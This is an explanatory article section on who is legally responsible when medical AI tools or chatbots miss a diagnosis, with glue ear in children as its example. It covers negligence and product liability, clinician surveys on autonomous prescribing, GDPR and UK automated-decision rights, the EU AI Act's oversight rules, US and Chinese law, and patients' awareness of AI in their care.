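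General chatbots are even further from meeting these conditions. They accept almost any question, users decide what to tell them, and companies often replace the underlying models. They are also tested differently. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis of evaluations of "agentic" AI, which found that 83% measured technical correctness but only 5% looked at how systems behave over time. The 98% figure for DERM and the 87% figure for LumineticsCore are no evidence of a chatbot's accuracy.

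The methods could carry over in part to chatbots. A health service could offer a chatbot for a single complaint, such as earache in children over two, and have it refer any child with a danger symptom to a nurse. The service could record every family the chatbot advised to stay at home and phone a random sample of them a few days later. If 1% of those children had needed a doctor, the service would have to reach about 300 families to be 95% sure of hearing about at least one such child. A company whose chatbot answers questions from anonymous users has no list of families to call.

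## Who is responsible, and what patients can demand

If software misses a child's glue ear, responsibility could lie with the clinician who relied on the result, the health service that chose the tool, or the company that made it. The family has two main kinds of claim.

In a negligence claim, the family argues that a clinician or hospital harmed the child by failing to take reasonable care. In a product liability claim, the family argues that a defect in a product the maker sold harmed the child. Many legal systems don't require the family to prove that the maker was careless, but it is often unclear whether software counts as a product.

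An error alone proves neither claim. In the example of 10,000 children, the tool missed 200 cases. If the maker had stated the tool's sensitivity honestly and the doctor had good reason to rely on the tool, a court could decide that it had worked as described and that the doctor had been careful. A child whose case was missed would then have been harmed with nobody legally at fault. The family would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference, which is hard for a condition that often clears by itself.

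### When a clinician accepted the result

Lawyers are most familiar with a family's claim when a clinician made the final decision. Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, explain that the physician might be responsible because they should have verified the tool's output. The hospital may share the liability if it used an untested tool, trained its staff badly or arranged too little oversight, and the developer may be liable if the system was flawed. Shao and colleagues say guidance is still needed on how to divide responsibility fairly.

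In practice, the claim is usually against the health care provider. Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, said that in most US states providers are liable for harm to a patient whether or not they used an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

Doctors may also take a legal risk when they reject a tool's result. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that such doctors are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. For glue ear, the risk would mostly come from overruling a positive result, because if the child turned out to have the disease, there would be a record that the software had been right and the doctor wrong. Overruling an all-clear usually leads only to an extra appointment. Fear of being sued could therefore give doctors another reason to defer to the software,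 even when it raises a false alarm.

### When an autonomous tool issued the result

If no clinician reviewed the result, the family can't argue that one misjudged it. They could still argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the tool, using it on unsuitable patients or failing to audit it, or that the tool was defective. Anderson told Tanner that the health system is currently responsible, but that hospitals and the leading AI companies are in "a standoff" over who will be responsible for autonomous AI agents.

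He thinks this may change. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to receive any money a court awards, but the patient would still have to prove the claim.

No court seems to have ruled yet on who is liable when an autonomous tool misses a disease. Courts have issued rulings in two American disputes about other kinds of medical software, but only about documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* describes lawsuits by two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery in which the surgeons used TruDi, a navigation system with AI features made by Acclarent. One patient alleges that the system misreported where the surgeon's instruments were. Acclarent's parent company says no evidence links the AI to the injuries.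 In September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redacted documents. In the other case, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about an algorithm that families say it used to stop paying for care.

Neither ruling decided who was at fault, but the outcome of a case about a diagnostic tool could depend on access to documents. A family knows about one missed diagnosis, but probably only the company and the hospital know how many cases the tool missed in testing, which children the test left out, and whether anyone had complained before.

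### When a parent asked a chatbot

A parent who relied on a consumer chatbot may be able to sue only the company behind it. According to Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI*, Scott Winters's lawsuit over ChatGPT's advice about his dizziness is reportedly the first to claim that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed someone who had asked for it.

OpenAI's spokesman responded that the chatbot isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. A court may have to decide how far such a disclaimer protects a company if its chatbot also told a user, as Winters alleges, that his symptoms were "not something dangerous". In a case about a child, the company might also argue that the parent ignored its warnings.

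You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer whom 吕 and colleagues interviewed, gave a similar account of Chinese law. He said liability would depend on whether the company had warned users adequately and how dangerous the question was. A company that failed to take reasonable precautions might be liable if its chatbot gave risky medication instructions in a life-threatening situation. In other cases, courts would consider the warnings, the user's behaviour and the harm, without automatically blaming either side.

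### The clinician who only signs

Holding a clinician responsible for every result can be unfair. A clinician who signs off a long list of results has little control over them, and even careful reviewers miss many of a tool's errors. Blaming the clinician also gives the hospital and the tool's maker less reason to fix the list or the tool.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection about autonomous prescribing, in which software issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. The paper surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe; 75% were physicians and 11% worked in pediatrics. At most 5% supported autonomous prescribing of new drugs or of refills for high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for patients with them.

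About two-thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) said they would not permit AI to prescribe unless it escalated low-confidence cases to a clinician. On a five-point scale, where three would mean as safe as a system that never escalates, they rated a system with reliable confidence figures at 3.71 and one with unreliable figures at 2.06. They therefore thought unreliable escalation was less safe than none, perhaps because people would trust it. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold.

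To find out whom the clinicians would blame, LaRocco and colleagues described four cases in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. The AI's confidence was either low or high. In two cases it acted without disclosing its confidence, and in the other two it disclosed its confidence and referred the prescription to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents rated the responsibility of the developer, regulator, health system, clinician and patient from zero to five.

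On average, respondents gave the three organisations more responsibility than the two individuals in all four cases. But the average for individuals combined the clinician with the patient, who always had the lowest score, so it understates how much they blamed the clinician. The gap was smallest when the AI had been unsure and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway.

LaRocco and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that clinicians accept more liability when a tool discloses its uncertainty and lets them decide. Among the cases that went to a clinician, respondents gave the clinician only 0.16 points more responsibility when the AI's confidence was low than when it was high. The cases with and without disclosure also differed in whether a clinician had reviewed the prescription, so the survey can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

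Sixty-seven clinicians answered an open question about what AI developers were neglecting. Their main worry was that clinicians would get the blame for the software's mistakes. One wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI". Another thought clinicians who took on the liability should get extra pay.

The survey is only indirect evidence about diagnosis. A wrong prescription can injure a patient immediately, whereas a doctor can often correct a wrong diagnosis of glue ear at the next visit. Most respondents also worked for a single university-linked hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that people with strong objections were more likely to reply. Still, clinicians who sign off on diagnoses could reasonably have the same worry about blame.

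LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility according to why the software was unsure. If a child's ear was unlike anything in the training data, the maker would be more responsible, because it should have built the tool to detect such cases. If the case would have been ambiguous to anyone, the clinician who made the final decision would be more responsible. This is sensible in principle, but it requires the tool to distinguish the two situations reliably, and it doesn't cover cases where the tool was confident but wrong.

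The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to move much of the liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. It would hold hospitals, insurers and others responsible for harmful errors that result when they require the use of a particular tool. An AMA brief, described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities.

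The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this outcome. Shielding doctors from liability could also leave patients worse off if those patients couldn't then prove a case against the maker. The insurance requirement would help only with claims that succeed.

Patients often worry about who would answer for a mistake, and they have good reasons to want a named clinician to be responsible. If responsibility is spread among a hospital, a software company and a regulator, each can send the family to the others.

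The person who explains a mistake doesn't have to be the one who pays for it. According to 吕 and colleagues, a hospital in China that follows an AI's wrong suggestion is liable to the patient first, and can then seek to recover the cost from its staff, or from the supplier if the software was defective. The family therefore doesn't have to work out what went wrong inside the software before making a claim. A named clinician could still explain what happened, and it would be fair to hold that person responsible for the decision if they had the time, information and authority to reject the result.

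### Automated decisions in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives patients in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has given express consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

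The rules for health data are stricter. According to ISW Legal's *Chapter 3 · Rights of the Data Subject*, such decisions can use health data only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under the law, and there must be suitable safeguards. Where the decision rests on consent or a contract, patients can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

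If an EU clinic used the glue-ear tool to send children home without a clinician's check, a parent could therefore ask whether anyone had considered the result, explain that the child still wasn't responding to speech, and ask for a person to reconsider. The clinic might argue that an all-clear for a mild condition has no significant effect. The parent's case would be stronger if the result had kept the child off a waiting list.

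Article 22 doesn't apply if a doctor makes the decision with the tool's help. This gives clinics a reason to have someone approve every result, however quickly. The lawyer Thomas Helbing warns in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that a purely formal confirmation isn't enough to avoid Article 22. But a parent would find it hard to prove that a doctor had approved a result without thinking.

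The UK replaced Article 22 with new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, don't apply to earlier decisions, and generally make automated decisions easier, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. However, Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. A British clinic that wants software alone to make significant decisions about patients still needs their explicit consent, unless the decisions serve a substantial public interest and are necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law.

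Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The official text, *Rights of the data subject*, leaves this phrase largely undefined, but ministers can make regulations on what counts, with Parliament's approval. If a quick signature counted as meaningful, a clinic could avoid the rules by having someone sign every patient's result. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026.

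When the rules do apply, the organisation must give the patient information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A parent could use these rights to challenge an all-clear that no clinician had reviewed. But the rules don't require the person who intervenes to be a clinician, or set a deadline, so an organisation might comply by having an administrator reply after two months. A good escalation pathway would offer more than the law requires, although ministers can add requirements about how and when organisations must provide these safeguards.

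### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, overrule its output and stop it.

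These requirements apply to the system's design and don't entitle a patient to have a clinician review each result. For some uses of software that identifies people by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for diagnosis.

The Act also creates a right to an explanation, but it will rarely help with a diagnosis. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for the main reasons for a decision and the AI's role in it only if the system is on a list called Annex III, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. AI medical devices mostly come under Annex I instead, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. AlgoSoc adds that the Act's right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. A parent with questions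 about a diagnostic tool may do better to use the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about solely automated decisions.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to slow progress in writing technical standards and setting up national systems for checking compliance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period that gives some tools already on the market longer. Until the rules apply, a parent can't rely on the Act's oversight requirements for most diagnostic tools, though the existing law on medical devices still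 applies.

### The United States and China

American patients have no general federal right to have a person review an automated diagnosis. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether makers can sell a device and for which patients, but it doesn't regulate how doctors practise. A parent can ask whether the FDA has cleared a tool for their child's age and for use without a clinician. If either answer is no, the parent has a good reason to ask for a clinician's opinion.

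LaRocco and colleagues describe how federal policy on more autonomous software is developing. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA still assumed a human would interpret a device's output and make the clinical decision. Its January 2026 guidance placed autonomous agents under FDA regulation. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would allow authorised AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Utah's pilot already lets an AI agent process renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions.

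Some states give patients more rights, so a parent's rights can change when the family moves to another state. Since 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. A Texas law from the same year requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients they are using it and to review the records it produces.

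In China, You told 吕 and colleagues, medical AI is an auxiliary tool that can't issue a legally valid diagnosis or prescription by itself, and a licensed physician must review, confirm and sign the document. The makers of the glue-ear tool work with Chinese hospitals, so this rule could affect how clinics use it. A parent in China can ask which physician signed the diagnosis and what that physician examined.

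However, a signature doesn't prove that the physician checked carefully. China has no specific rules on liability for AI diagnosis, so courts rely on general principles of fault. According to You, they would look at whether the product was defective, whether the doctor or company gave proper warnings, and whether the hospital kept complete records. A record of what the physician thought before seeing the AI's answer would help a court far more than a signature.

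### Rights that depend on knowing about the AI

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge a wrong decision when they can't see why it was made. Patients and parents who think a doctor made the decision can't object to its being automated, and they don't know to ask how the software was involved.

Many patients probably don't know whether AI has been used in their care. In an August 2026 report, Pew Research Center found that only 16% of US adults said their health care providers had ever used AI in their care, while 46% weren't sure. Of that 16%, only 22% said they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it. The 37% who said their providers had not used AI may include people whose doctors used it without telling them.

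In the same survey, 81% said a provider should tell them if AI makes a diagnosis, and 10% said this wasn't necessary. Almost the same share wanted to be told if AI explains their lab results, but 56% wanted to be told if it schedules their appointments. Among White adults, 86% wanted to be told about AI in diagnosis, compared with 64% of Black adults.

Pew found that 63% of people also wanted more say in whether providers use AI, while 21% were comfortable with the amount they had. More than half (53%) said they had little or no say. Telling people about the AI wouldn't by itself give them more say, because a parent who learns about the software only when the result arrives has had no chance to ask for a doctor instead.

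A parent who doesn't know about the AI can still ask for a second opinion, and a doctor who examines the child might find the fluid. But the parent might assume a doctor had already considered the child's history, and see little reason to ask another one. If the family does complain, the clinic might look for a mistake by its staff and never check whether the software had missed fluid in other children.

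Reis and colleagues found that people tend to trust medical advice less when they believe AI was involved, so disclosure might also lead some families to ignore a correct result. That is a reason to explain the tool's role carefully, but not to hide it. For glue ear, the letter with the result could say whether a clinician had reviewed it and how many affected children the tool misses. It could also tell parents whom to call if their child still seems not to hear, and how soon to expect a reply.
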